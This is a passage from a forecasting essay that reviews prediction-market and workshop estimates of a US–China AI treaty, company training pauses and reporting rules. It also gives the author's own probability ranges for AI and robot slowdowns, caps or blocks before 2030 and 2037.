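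Wording explains some of the remaining differences. An agreement can be much looser than a treaty, which may be why forecasters gave a 9% chance to an agreement before 2029 but only 5% to a treaty before 2030. Signing a treaty is also easier than becoming a party to it. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 26% chance that the United States and China would sign one by 2030 but only 16% that they would be party to one. The forecast for signing had been 35% in January, according to Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, though only 19 people had contributed.

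Forecasters have sometimes been too sceptical about milder measures. The workshop gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered this five months later, although Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The participants also gave Altman and Hassabis about a 25% chance each of publicly opposing an AI race by 2025. Neither did so by then, but both endorsed pacing in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, so the participants may have underestimated their willingness to oppose a race.

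The forecasts about company pauses also look low in hindsight. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of the three would pause all training runs above a certain size before 2026. None did, but eleven months after the deadline Anthropic postponed its next big run. Both that delay and OpenAI's interruption in October seem to meet the wording of the Kalshi contract, which stood at 13% in June. But Anthropic's delay probably set progress back by two or three days, so even a correct forecast of a "pause" is very weak evidence about the chance of a block.

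The June forecasts were made before most of what happened in 2026, including Amodei's essays and METR's report on Anthropic. In July James Pethokoukis, a policy writer who supports rapid AI progress, wrote in *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown* that prediction markets had made him take a slowdown more seriously. He had doubted that governments would do much to delay AI because of failed attempts to regulate social media, the economic benefits of AI, polarisation in Washington, the Trump administration's limited ability to manage a major effort, and competition with China. Those reasons still apply, but most of them bear more on whether governments will agree a law or treaty than on whether companies will slow themselves down.

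### Ranges for AI and for robots

The ranges below are the author's own judgement. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) warns that putting a probability on a vague intuition can make it look rigorous when no validated method produced the number. The paper is about human extinction, but the warning also applies to estimates of a worldwide halt on AI, which has no close precedent.

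Each range is the chance that the outcome begins before the stated year because of deliberate intervention. "Robots" here means general-purpose robots, including humanoids.

| Outcome | AI, before 2030 | AI, before 2037 | Robots, before 2030 | Robots, before 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown: the best systems in the world arrive at least six months late | 15–30% | 35–60% | 5–10% | 20–35% |
| Cap: nobody passes a set level for three years | 2–6% | 7–17% | Under 1% | 2–5% |
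| Block: nobody develops more capable systems for three years | 1–3% | 4–10% | Under 1% | 1–3% |

The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. A block is the strictest kind of cap, and a block or a cap would also be a slowdown.

**A block on AI.** The estimate starts from a 2–4% yearly chance that the United States and China agree to a binding halt, which gives 6–12% over three years and 18–34% over ten. About half of such halts might last three years, and perhaps half of those would also stop everyone else able to continue AI development. That leaves roughly 1.5–3% over three years and 5–8% over ten, and the ranges in the table are slightly wider. The ten-year figure is too high if superintelligence arrives in 2028, because the later years would no longer count. A disaster that frightened every government at once would make it too low. After an AI disaster that killed thousands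 of people, a 10–20% chance of a block within the next few years would be more reasonable.

**A slowdown of AI** is much more likely because American companies have a big enough lead to slow down by six months without China's cooperation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A argues that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down. But the voluntary delays of 2026 add up to weeks at most, and because Trump opposes a slowdown, the estimated chance of one in the next three years is well below 50%.

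Governments would find a cap on the most capable AI models easier to accept than a complete block, since companies could keep improving models below the cap. Voluntary caps have a poor record. The Business Times reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which their models would warrant caution, then moved them as competition grew. A lasting worldwide cap would probably need the same kind of inspections as a block.

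Restrictions on AI use in a particular country or profession are far more likely than any of these. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites regulation as a major reason AI might take more than three years to go from being able to do most office jobs to doing half of them.

**Robots.** Local caps on robots already exist, such as the one on dock cranes. A worldwide block is much less likely than for AI, because robots have no bottleneck like advanced chips. Much of the slowdown range comes from the chance that a halt on frontier AI would also hold back robot software. The range is lower than for AI partly because a law can delay robots only if they would otherwise have been ready. If Brooks is right that robot hands will stay far worse than human ones until 2036, a ban on robot carers passed in 2028 might have no effect for years.
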